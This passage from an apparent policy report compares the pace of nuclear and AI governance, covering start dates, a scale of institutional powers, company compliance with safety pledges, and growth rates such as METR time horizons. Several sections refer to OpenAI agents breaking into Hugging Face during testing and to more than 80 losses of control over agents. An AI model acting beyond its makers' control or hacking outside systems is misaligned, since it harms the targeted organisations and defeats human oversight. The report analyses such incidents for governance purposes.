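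The pairing is still weak. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and the agents did something their makers had tried to prevent, whereas the bomb worked as intended. The experts interviewed in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) had a smaller precedent in mind, a "Three Mile Island for AI". The Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania happened in 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened. A comparison with that accident would look at how well existing bodies reacted, so their founding dates would not matter.

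The break-in also wasn't clearly the first serious incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not bring regulation by itself and pointed to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed American officials that April. A commentary in Lawfare argues that OpenAI turned its account of the breach into something like a product demonstration, though it does not accuse the company of staging the attack. If companies can influence which incidents seem historic, a start date that depends on an incident is unreliable. But the state lawsuit and the involvement of fifteen attorneys general are good evidence that this incident mattered to people with no interest in advertising OpenAI's models.

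### The view that AI has had no Hiroshima

Many people would reject every AI date in the table because they think the real event hasn't happened yet. Yvette Cooper, then British foreign secretary, came close to this view in *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026), an essay published on 6 July, two days before the main attack on Hugging Face began. Cooper wrote that international agreement on nuclear technology came only after Hiroshima and that the world cannot wait for an "AI equivalent", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for AI Hiroshima*. Cooper was calling for action, but others could find the same premise reassuring, because if the disaster is still ahead, every institute and law so far has come early.

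Some scholarship supports the premise. Hatz notes that several studies compare the present to the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test in July 1945, with human-level or superhuman AI in place of the bomb. Governments had little in place to control the bomb by the end of that period. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 that neither country would use it without the other's consent, and American officials had a bill in draft, but both were secret. AI governance in 2026 is well ahead of that.

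This comparison can only favor AI. The start date is still in the future, so there is no interval to measure, and each year without a catastrophe makes the institutions look earlier, whether or not they do anything. The British institute had been open for 32 months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI admitted responsibility, the institute's staff had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the attack, were getting better at long hacking operations, but the institute had no authority over OpenAI's tests.

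AI may also never have an event like Hiroshima to count from. On a Times of Israel blog, Yashwant Singh predicts that no single event will force governments to act together and that much of the damage will be locked in before it becomes undeniable. *Warning shots*, a forum post, argues that one AI incident could kill everyone and that a smaller disaster might not come first. If either is right, being built before a catastrophe is a poor test of whether an institution is early. Toby Ord, another of the scholars in Hatz's review, rejects plans to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and Ord expects rival AI teams to be similarly close behind, which would leave very little time for that work.

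### How a convenient start date shows

A simple check is to keep the institutions fixed, move both start dates to another matching stage, and see whether the same side is still faster. The claim that AI got its first national safety body sooner fails this check because it depends on the start date. The British institute came six months sooner after ChatGPT than the AEC did after Hiroshima, but it took three years longer if the counts start from 2012 and 1938.

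The comparison of first laws depends less on the starting date, because the United States in 1946 was faster than the EU in 2024 on both pairs of dates, by eight months on one and four years on the other. But this holds only if the EU's Act counts as the first AI law. China's chatbot rules took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT, which is faster than the American twelve months, but almost eleven years after the 2012 breakthrough, which is slower than the American 7.6 years.

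The worst distortions come from comparing different stages of the two histories. The IAEA came 18.6 years after the discovery of fission, and the British institute came 11 months after ChatGPT, so an optimist can say that AI governance moved twenty times as fast. Both numbers are correct, but the first covers the time from a laboratory result to an international inspectorate, and the second the time from a product launch to a national testing team. A pessimist can make AI governance look fourteen times slower by comparing the 13.8 years from the 2012 breakthrough to the EU's power to fine developers with the single year from Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act.

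## Counting bodies or counting powers

Four years after ChatGPT, AI governance has many more institutions than nuclear governance had four years after Hiroshima, so it is far ahead by that measure.

That count is biased toward whatever is easy to set up. A government can open a research office or sign a declaration without asking a company or a rival to give anything up, and others can copy it within months. The count also gives equal weight to bodies with very unequal powers. India's institute, which mostly coordinates other people's research, adds one to the total, and so does the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned all the plutonium in the country. The AEC's *Report to the Congress* (1947) describes separate divisions for research, production, engineering and military application. If Congress had made each division an agency, the American total would have quadrupled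 without anyone gaining a new power.

### A five-step scale

Asking what an institution can do to someone who refuses to cooperate is more useful than counting institutions. The scale below is this report's own and is not established in the literature.

1. A declaration, meaning a public promise by governments or companies that nobody can enforce.
2. A body that advises, or that tests with the consent of those it tests.
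3. A legal duty with penalties.
4. A power to inspect or to stop an activity, whether or not the operator agrees.
5. A treaty between rivals, each of whom can verify what the other is doing.

Institutions don't have to take the steps in order, and the AEC started on the fourth. The table lists the first institution to reach each step, followed by later examples. Times are counted from Hiroshima for nuclear institutions and from the release of ChatGPT for AI institutions.

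| Step | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | Agreed Declaration, 3 months. Later: Atoms for Peace | White House commitments, 8 months. Later: four summit declarations, Seoul commitments, White House Accord |
| 2. Advice, or testing by consent | UN Atomic Energy Commission, 5½ months. Later: Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | British and American institutes, 11 months. Later: the other institutes |
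| 3. Legal duty with penalties | US Atomic Energy Act, 12 months | Chinese Interim Measures, 8½ months. Later: US reporting order, 14 months (revoked after a year), and California's SB 53, 37 months |
| 4. Power to inspect or stop | AEC, 17 months. Later: IAEA, 12 years, where a state had agreed | Chinese internet regulator, 8½ months. Later: South Korean ministry, 38 months, and European Commission, 44 months |
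| 5. Treaty verified between rivals | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 18 years. Later: SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 27 years | None after 4 years |

Nuclear governance reached the first two steps sooner than AI governance, though they roughly tie on the second if the British taskforce of spring 2023 counts as a body. The British institute's six-month lead over the AEC comes from comparing a body on the second step with one on the fourth.

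AI was quicker at the third and fourth steps only if the Chinese rules count, and those rules deal mainly with political and illegal content. Without them, the first legal duty aimed at severe risks is President Biden's reporting order, at 14 months, and the first power to investigate developers is South Korea's, at 38 months. Nuclear governance was then quicker at every step it shares with AI.

If the Chinese rules are excluded because of their purpose, the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) might have to be excluded too, since it was not founded to restrain the American bomb programme. In its *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947), the AEC said it had "pressed the production of fissionable materials and the improvement of atomic weapons". But it also decided who could get uranium, which directly affected who else could build a bomb. Checking a chatbot's politics does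 much less to limit dangerous abilities, so leaving China out seems right, though anyone who cares only whether a power exists would include it.

The most forceful American use of the fourth step relied on export controls, a legal power that existed long before ChatGPT. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. The table leaves out this power because it wasn't created for AI. Any list of new institutions would also miss it, even though it mattered more than any of them during those few weeks.

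The IAEA is also hard to place. Its inspectors at first needed a government's consent, which suggests the second step, but once a government accepted safeguards on a plant, the inspectors had a right to enter it. Even the NPT didn't let the superpowers inspect each other, so the IAEA falls short of the fifth step.

AI has not reached the fifth step at all. This is weak evidence of slowness, because the American and Chinese governments have until early 2041 to match the test ban and until early 2050 to match the caps on missile launchers. (The Antarctic Treaty came a little before the test ban and did allow inspections, but on a continent where neither superpower had weapons to give up.)

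### Mistakes that inflate the count

Lists of institutions include new bodies too early, when they have only been announced. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) appeared in early October, and someone compiling a list could have counted the force that day. A month later the White House said that Trump had formally established the force, but his administration still had not explained how it would monitor what the companies had promised in the Accord.

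Renamed bodies are easy to count twice. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the former US AI Safety Institute. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute and now the AI Security Institute. The two bodies have had seven names between them. The nuclear record has a milder version of this problem, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of 1975 took over work the AEC was already doing.

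A law can also be signed before it is fully in operation. For the EU AI Act's first two years, nobody could fine a model developer under it, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. The Atomic Energy Act's licensing system also depended on further rules, although its secrecy offences did not. The AEC issued its first regulation, on transfers of uranium and thorium, on 17 March 1947, and it took effect two weeks later, almost 20 months after Hiroshima. In July the commissioners were only starting to prepare a second regulation, on equipment for making bomb material. Until it was ready, they relied on export controls and on contact with the manufacturers.

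### Money and staff

An institution needs people to use its powers, so resources are a second measure. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That sum is a ceiling, since the congressional statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* allows "up to" $10 million. The statement also allows at least $55 million for AI research at the centre's parent agency. The British AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

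The early AEC was much larger. It took over an army project with more than 5,000 direct employees and more than 50,000 contractor employees. At the end of May 1947 it had 4,133 employees of its own, and 41,513 people worked on its projects in all. For the year beginning that July, the president asked Congress to give it $250 million, plus authority to sign contracts worth another $250 million. The first $250 million alone is 25 times the American centre's budget, or well over 300 times after adjusting for inflation.

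But hardly any of that money paid for oversight. The AEC's largest activity and expense was producing bomb material. The commissioners also ran towns such as Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where 36,000 people lived on AEC land and the commissioners had to deal with sewers, buses and ten elementary schools. In AI, employees find their own housing, and companies pay for the equivalent of the bomb-material factories.

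A fairer comparison is between an AI safety institute and the part of the AEC that regulated other people, which was probably small. Fewer than 200 AEC employees worked in Washington. The manager of the New York office, which also bought the AEC's ore, administered the uranium regulation. The British institute may well have more specialists in AI risk than the AEC had working on regulation in 1947.

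But the AEC needed fewer regulators because it owned what it had to control. By July 1947 its staff had completed more than 400 security inspections of facilities without having to negotiate access with an independent developer. A larger budget would let the American centre hire more testers, but the testers would still need the companies' permission.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Institutions on the first step can still achieve something if people keep their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested this for the pledges that began in July 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores,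 and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting models from theft.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its models well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Companies that make no audio or image models get full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the American institute. Wang and colleagues put much of the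 blame on the pledges, which were vague and had no monitoring mechanism.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because each company had to publish a safety plan before the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge by then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the eventual 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a plan by late 2025.

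*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the plans' content. It comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and scores the twelve plans on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most of them could do much better without inventing anything, even though the criteria hold a young industry to older industries' standards.

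Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the plans, but a company may do more or less than its plan requires, and it is often impossible to tell which. Most of the plans use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so a company can skip those steps without breaking its plan. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) addresses this problem by suggesting that each commitment be turned into specific controls that a reviewer can check, as auditors already do in finance.

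In the newest grading, from July 2026, seven outside experts chosen by the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts judged the companies against their own idea of adequate safety, so the grades are not compliance rates. The institute has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development since 2023.

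Its findings about the direction of change are more useful. Five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, published or updated fuller plans as legal deadlines for doing so approached in the EU and the United States. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally, a step no law required.

The nearest nuclear equivalent is the AEC's assessment of its own uranium regulation. Its staff had consulted almost every group affected, and the commissioners reported that acceptance was "prompt and wholehearted". Regulators tend to describe their own rules this way, but a company that refused to comply with this one would have been breaking the law.

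### Whether soft institutions lead to hard law

Defenders of voluntary bodies can reply that it is too early to expect this much of them. Governments did not know in 2023 what to require of a frontier AI developer. Testers had to learn what the models could do, and pledges let companies try out safety practices before legislators made any of them compulsory. On this view, the first two steps prepare for the third and fourth.

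The part about expertise is well supported. DSIT (2026), the British institute's parent department, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. Testers in other countries also use its free software, Inspect. DSIT is not a neutral source, but a British government that decided to license frontier AI next year would need the institute's staff and would struggle to hire such people quickly.

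Safety plans are the best AI example of a promise becoming law. In Seoul in May 2024, companies volunteered to write them. By January 2026, less than 20 months later, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish them, with fines for violations. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must also supply such plans to the AI Office. Legislators would have found it much harder to demand these plans if a dozen companies had not already written them. But the law has the same weakness as the pledge, since each company writes its own plan and, as Stelling and colleagues note, it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

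Other AI cases fit less well. The Chinese regulator began with binding rules, and the European Commission drafted the AI Act before any institute existed. Britain has the better funded of the two original institutes but still has no frontier AI law. In the United States, companies meant their 2023 pledges to last until regulation arrived. Biden's reporting order came three months later, but President Trump revoked it, and in September 2026 six companies signed new pledges. These include audits by outsiders whom the companies choose. The day before the companies signed, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) opposed this arrangement and proposed a federal clearinghouse to accredit and assign auditors.

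The nuclear record is mixed too. The UN commission of 1946 spent more than two years on technical studies and wrote three reports, but they led to no binding control. The AEC never had a soft stage, because it inherited the army's scientists and laboratories on the day it got its powers. The IAEA supports the argument best, because it opened with few rights but was the obvious choice when the NPT's negotiators needed an inspectorate.

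In both successful cases, lawmakers or treaty negotiators wanted binding rules and could use something a voluntary scheme had already made. The scheme did little to make them want those rules. Binding rules came quickly in California, but the IAEA existed for more than twelve and a half years before the NPT took effect. If the same interval applied to the British institute, a law making its tests compulsory would arrive in the summer of 2036.

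## Measuring speed against the growth of the technology

The British AI Safety Institute opened 11 months after ChatGPT's release, while the AEC took 17 months after Hiroshima to start work. But if frontier AI changed more in those 11 months than nuclear weapons did in 17, the British institute arrived later in the development of its technology. Relative speed measures this by counting how many times the technology doubled before the institution appeared:

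doublings = months from the start date to the institution ÷ months the technology takes to double

A lower number of doublings means the institution opened earlier in the technology's growth. If the technology doubles every six months and a safety body opens after 12 months, the technology has already doubled twice, and the body has to deal with something four times as large as it was at the start.

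Calendar speed is better for judging how hard legislators worked, because a year has the same number of working days whatever they are regulating. Speed relative to the technology's growth is better for judging whether an institution arrived in time, because people design institutions around the technology they can see. This relative speed can be calculated from real growth rates for AI and nuclear technology, unlike in MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, though people disagree about what to measure.

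### How fast the bomb grew

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times as much. That is about ten doublings in 103 months, or one every 10.3 months.

Yield grew unevenly. In the 12 months after Hiroshima, the Americans exploded three more bombs, all of the Nagasaki design, with yields a little over 20 kilotons. Yield therefore grew by about half a doubling that year, all of it within three days of Hiroshima. By May 1951 the record was 225 kilotons, less than four doublings in almost six years. The first full test of a hydrogen bomb, on 1 November 1952, yielded about 10 megatons, adding five and a half doublings in 18 months.

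Bomb yields nearly stopped growing after 1954. The Americans never tested a bigger bomb, and the Soviet record of about 50 megatons, set in 1961, added less than two doublings. If yields had kept doubling every 10.3 months until the NPT took effect in 1970, the largest bomb would have yielded several million megatons. The formula is reliable only while growth is steady, so counting the doublings that happened is better over longer periods.

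The size of the American stockpile grew more evenly. These are estimates from NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, compiled by an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals:

| Year | US warheads | Doublings since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 11 | 0.9 |
| 1947 | 32 | 2.4 |
| 1948 | 110 | 4.2 |
| 1949 | 235 | 5.3 |
| 1951 | 640 | 6.7 |
| 1954 | 2,063 | 8.4 |
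| 1957 | 6,444 | 10.1 |

The government has since declassified its own count in stages, including the figures for 1949 to 1961 in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The official count starts lower than NRDC's estimates, with 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946 and 170 in 1949. From 1945 to 1949, the stockpile doubled about every nine months on NRDC's estimates and every seven and a half months on the official count. The stockpile was so small in 1945 that a difference of four bombs noticeably changes the growth rate.

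The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2024). It had doubled a little more than twice in the previous ten years, so the diplomats who negotiated the NPT faced a much slower arms race than the UN commission had.

The number of nuclear-armed states grew slowest of all. It doubled from one to two when the Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, and doubled again to four when France tested one in February 1960. Allison counts nine today, which is just over three doublings in eighty years. Someone who worries mainly about the spread of the bomb could fairly say that the AEC opened before the number of nuclear states had doubled at all, and that the IAEA opened after only one and a half doublings, when there were three.

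### How fast AI is growing

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR measures it. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as picking out a particular kind of file from a list, and the longest take 30 hours. They paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and used the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. Then they ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve:

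success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate is one half when t equals h, so the horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage rather than how long the model works. Models usually finish faster than people do.

Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. A model that completed one-hour tasks half the time could therefore complete only 10- to 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that, at the rate of growth then current, raising the success rate on a given task from 50% to 80% would take another 14 months, or two doublings of the task length models could handle. An employer may want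 to wait for the higher success rate, but a criminal who can try an attack repeatedly may not need it.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR first published this seven-month rate in March 2025, and it is now out of date. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026, when the best public models had reached horizons of 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

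The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks left to measure the model properly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Relative speed depends only on the doubling time, so such an error would have little effect on the comparison here.

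Computing capacity is easier to count. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates for the research group Epoch AI that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from a factor of about six in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total capacity of all AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. Epoch AI also finds that developers have increased the computing used to train leading language models about fivefold each year since 2020, or doubled it about every five months.

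Better chips can do more than these totals suggest. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much in a year as computing power did. This capacity is probably the closest AI equivalent to the nuclear warhead stockpile, since it limits how many agents can work at once.

### Twelve months on each measure

Congress took 12 months to pass the Atomic Energy Act. The table gives the growth that fits into 12 months on each measure.

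| Measure | Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Largest nuclear yield, average for 1945–54 | 10.3 months | 1.2 |
| US stockpile, 1945–49, NRDC estimates | 9.1 months | 1.3 |
| US stockpile, 1945–49, official count | 7.5 months | 1.6 |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 1.3 |
| Total AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 7 months | 1.7 |
| Time horizon, 2019–25 | 7 months | 1.7 |
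| Computing used to train leading models, since 2020 | 5 months | 2.3 |
| Time horizon, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.3 |

If yield is the nuclear measure, AI grew faster at both the older and the current rate, so an AI body would have to open sooner than a nuclear one to be equally early. AI also grew faster than the nuclear stockpile, but at the older rate it was barely ahead of the official count. In the first year, the official stockpile went from 2 bombs to 9, which is 2.2 doublings and more than a year of AI growth at the older rate. NRDC's estimates for the same year give only 0.9 doublings. So it is unclear whether AI in 2023 was growing faster than the American arsenal in 1946. At the current rate, AI is clearly growing faster than any of the nuclear measures.

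But the current rate doesn't apply to institutions that governments founded in 2023, when time horizon was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the British institute came after 1.6 doublings of time horizon and the AEC came after 1.6 doublings of average yield, so the British lead of six months disappears. The Chinese chatbot rules and the Atomic Energy Act both came after 1.2 doublings. The EU AI Act came into force after about three doublings, which puts it further behind the Atomic Energy Act than it was in calendar time.

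Two later institutions took very different lengths of time to arrive, but in each case the technology had grown by nearly the same number of doublings. The European Commission gained the power to fine model developers 44 months after ChatGPT's release. By then, time horizons had doubled about eight and a half times, using Greenblatt's rates up to the end of 2025 and a doubling time of 3.6 months for 2026. The IAEA took twelve years, during which weapon yields doubled ten times, as did the stockpile on NRDC's figures.

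An international AI inspectorate would have to open by late 2034 to match the IAEA in calendar time. If speed is measured by doublings of the technology instead, it would have to open by around January 2027 to match the IAEA's ten, or by about June 2027 using the official stockpile count. Nobody is close to opening such a body, so measured by doublings, AI governance will almost certainly fall behind the nuclear record next year.

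This conclusion is fairly sensitive to the choice of measure. Total computing capacity doubles every seven months, so the tenth doubling after ChatGPT's release would end in September 2028. If the measure is instead the number of nuclear states, the IAEA arrived after only one and a half doublings, and an AI inspectorate is already long overdue.

### Whether the doublings are comparable

Doublings of yield and doublings of task length aren't equivalent, and neither measures danger directly. Even for nuclear weapons, destruction grows more slowly than yield. The radius of severe blast damage grows with the cube root of yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful wrecks an area only about a hundred times as large. Ten doublings of yield therefore produce about 6.6 doublings of destroyed area, and a doubling time of 10 months for yield becomes more than 15 months for area. Counting doublings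 also leaves out the change from no bombs to one, which probably mattered most.

The AI measures have a similar problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has a reliable scale like Celsius, on which every degree is the same size. A benchmark can show which of two models is better, but not by how much, because a small gain in score might be a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

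Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear case of this in METR's own data by reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the older growth rate than on the current one, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

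Even if all this is true, relative speed still has a narrower use. The number of doublings shows how far a technology has moved since people designed an institution to deal with it, which matters if growth makes the institution's work harder. The hydrogen bomb made a failure of nuclear inspection far worse, but an IAEA inspector weighs uranium the same way whether it could go into a 15-kiloton bomb or trigger a 15-megaton one. AI testers, however, need new tests as the models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was using in the spring of 2026, so METR had to build harder ones. The AI doublings are therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly an institute's tests become outdated, while the nuclear doublings overstate how much the inspectors lost by waiting.

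A separate criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on such tasks with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, the forecasts gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026. The forecasts extrapolate from a different index, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements. Naam also had little data from Anthropic. Still, if horizons on real work are doubling more slowly than every 3.6 months, AI institutions have more time than the table suggests.

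METR's own newer tests point to a similar limit. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But success at hacking is mostly easy to check, because an attacker can see at once whether a break-in worked. The faster measure of AI progress is therefore probably the right one for the risk that materialised at Hugging Face.

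### What sets the pace of AI's effects

Some researchers think growth in model capabilities is the wrong thing to measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in the models will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years and a faster model doesn't shorten them. Two of the three had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

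If they are right, the formula needs a different denominator. A regulator concerned with AI in hospitals should divide by the time it takes hospitals' use of AI to double, which could be years. The 44 months the EU took would then be perhaps one or two doublings, and calendar speed would be a fair guide.

This argument is persuasive for harms from ordinary use, such as lost jobs or bad medical advice, but less so for accidents and attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any hospital or bank had adopted them, and OpenAI was the only organisation that had to change its habits first. Kapoor and colleagues don't deny that capabilities will keep improving quickly. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to misuse instead of relying mainly on making the models safe.

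Their argument also applies to governments, because the habits and procedures that slow a hospital's use of AI also slow a ministry's response to it. Slow adoption therefore gives regulators extra time only if they move faster than the people they regulate. Michael Parekh's newsletter article *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026) cites a New York Times report in which a British member of Parliament said that governments think in years, not in weeks or months.

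The opposite worry is that the doubling time will keep shrinking as AI takes over AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

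Economists have suggested that such a speed-up would run into bottlenecks, since researchers need ideas and also computers to run experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that a twofold gain without more computing rules out the strongest versions of that view, but that a shortage of computing could still slow progress a little later on. Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful about AI's ability to do the research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones, and in their trial expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

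Both sides could be right, since AI can speed up the measurable parts of research while drug trials and office routines stay slow. An AI safety institute's job is to test frontier models, so its workload depends on how fast those models improve, even if other work changes slowly.

### Tests, rules and the next model

A tester or official may find it easier to think in model releases than in abstract doublings. For a sense of scale, Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, though this is only one interval at one company, and others are longer or shorter.

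METR says that measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. The American framework's voluntary early access period of up to 30 days would allow enough time for this, though tests with biologists or professional hackers may well take longer. Staffing limits testing more than time does. In spring 2026, METR had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it says it cannot promise to cover every model.

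Legislation moves more slowly than the models improve. California enacted SB 53 in under nine months, but at the pace of its Opus releases, Anthropic could release three new models in that time. At the current rate, models' time horizon would double five times, a 32-fold increase, during the 18-month wait for most of the SAFE AI Act's measures. If the trend held, the horizon would grow from 27 hours when the law passed to five months of a person's work before the evaluators had their full powers. Kwa and colleagues, extrapolating the older trend, had expected a one-month horizon to arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

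A fixed computing threshold in a law also becomes outdated as the technology grows. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which is 50 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and five times California's. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, they grow tenfold in about 17 months. A threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models will soon cover many ordinary ones, and officials with limited staff will have to choose which to focus on.

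A reasonable standard for keeping up with AI is that independent testers finish with each leading model before its release, and that an official with binding authority can act on their findings before the next model replaces it. Going by the Opus interval, the official would have about eleven weeks. This standard doesn't require a new law for every doubling, which nobody expected of Congress in 1946 either. The AEC could write and change uranium rules on its own because Congress had already given it the authority.

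The American government met the second half of this standard when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, though without a published test that other developers could learn from. The European Commission has clearer legal power but has been slower to use it. It had not opened a formal investigation 136 days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. That is longer than one doubling takes at the current rate, and OpenAI had released newer models by then.

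## State-built bombs and privately built AI

When American officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, they had to order a private company to withdraw it and find a law that might justify the order. The officials who ran the AEC in 1947 did not have this problem with the atomic bomb, because the government already owned it.

### What the government owned in 1946

Congress did not have to take over a private nuclear industry, because the army had paid for the factories and companies such as Union Carbide ran them under contract. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept this arrangement under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It gave the AEC ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb. Anyone else who held such material lost it and received compensation.

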